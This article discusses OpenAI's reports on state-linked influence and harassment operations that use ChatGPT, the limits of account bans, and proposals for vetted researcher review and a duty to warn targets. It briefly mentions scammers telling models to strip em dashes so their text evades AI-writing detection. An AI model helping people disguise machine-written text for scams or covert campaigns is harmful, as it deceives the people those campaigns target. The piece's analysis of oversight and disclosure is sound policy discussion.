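Some criminals are already adapting. OpenAI has seen scammers in Cambodia tell its models to remove em dashes, which many people regard as a sign of AI writing. The company thought they might be reacting to earlier bans or to public discussion of how to spot AI text.

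But the February report didn't deter everyone from using ChatGPT. The Russian operatives in Latin America used it to write about something they claimed to have done in May 2026, so they were still giving it their internal reports at least two months after the banned user's paperwork made international news. The people behind the June campaigns also used ChatGPT, although Chinese models could have written their short comments as easily. OpenAI called it "ironic" that they had chosen American AI for posts about American AI, and said it did not know why they had.

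Keeping quiet would not solve the problem, because a banned user finds out about the ban anyway. Nimmo said the aim was for the inconvenience of getting caught to outweigh the convenience of using the model. In 2024, for example, OpenAI banned an operation that relied on its models to write replies for what looked like hundreds of accounts, and the whole operation went offline for about ten weeks. The unit of the banned user in the 2026 report depended on ChatGPT far less, so losing the account probably disrupted its work very little.

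If Nimmo's approach works, careful operators will stop using OpenAI's models, and the company will increasingly see the careless ones. Governments and journalists should therefore be cautious about using its reports to measure how much covert activity there is. A fall in Chinese cases could mean that Chinese agencies are running fewer campaigns, or only that they have moved the work to their own computers.

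### Outside review and a duty to warn

Most proposals for new rules have followed the Canadian shooting. Van Dort argued for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, and Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation if OpenAI did not quickly change its approach, BetaKit reported. Both were responding to the danger of physical violence, and nobody seems to have proposed equivalent rules for an AI company that discovers a government harassing its critics abroad. The Curtis–Schiff bill in the US Senate would not require companies to tell victims anything.

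Outside review could follow Twitter's former practice of giving data to researchers such as Renée DiResta. AI companies would find it harder to release such data, because chat records may contain a dissident's address or accusations about their private life. Releasing the status reports in full could also spread the material the operators wanted people to see.

OpenAI could instead let a small number of vetted researchers read the records in confidence. They would not need to publish any of the user's words. In the February case, they could say whether the evidence supported the phrase "associated with Chinese law enforcement", whether the user had described 300 operators, and whether OpenAI had left out any contrary evidence. This would only be worthwhile if the researchers were free to publish a conclusion that embarrassed the company.

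A duty to warn could be similarly limited to cases where a company has identified a target by name and has good reason to think the harassment is real, with an exception where a warning would endanger someone or ruin a police investigation. OpenAI would have had little trouble reaching most of the targets it named in February, since three still had active X accounts and Safeguard Defenders is a public organisation.
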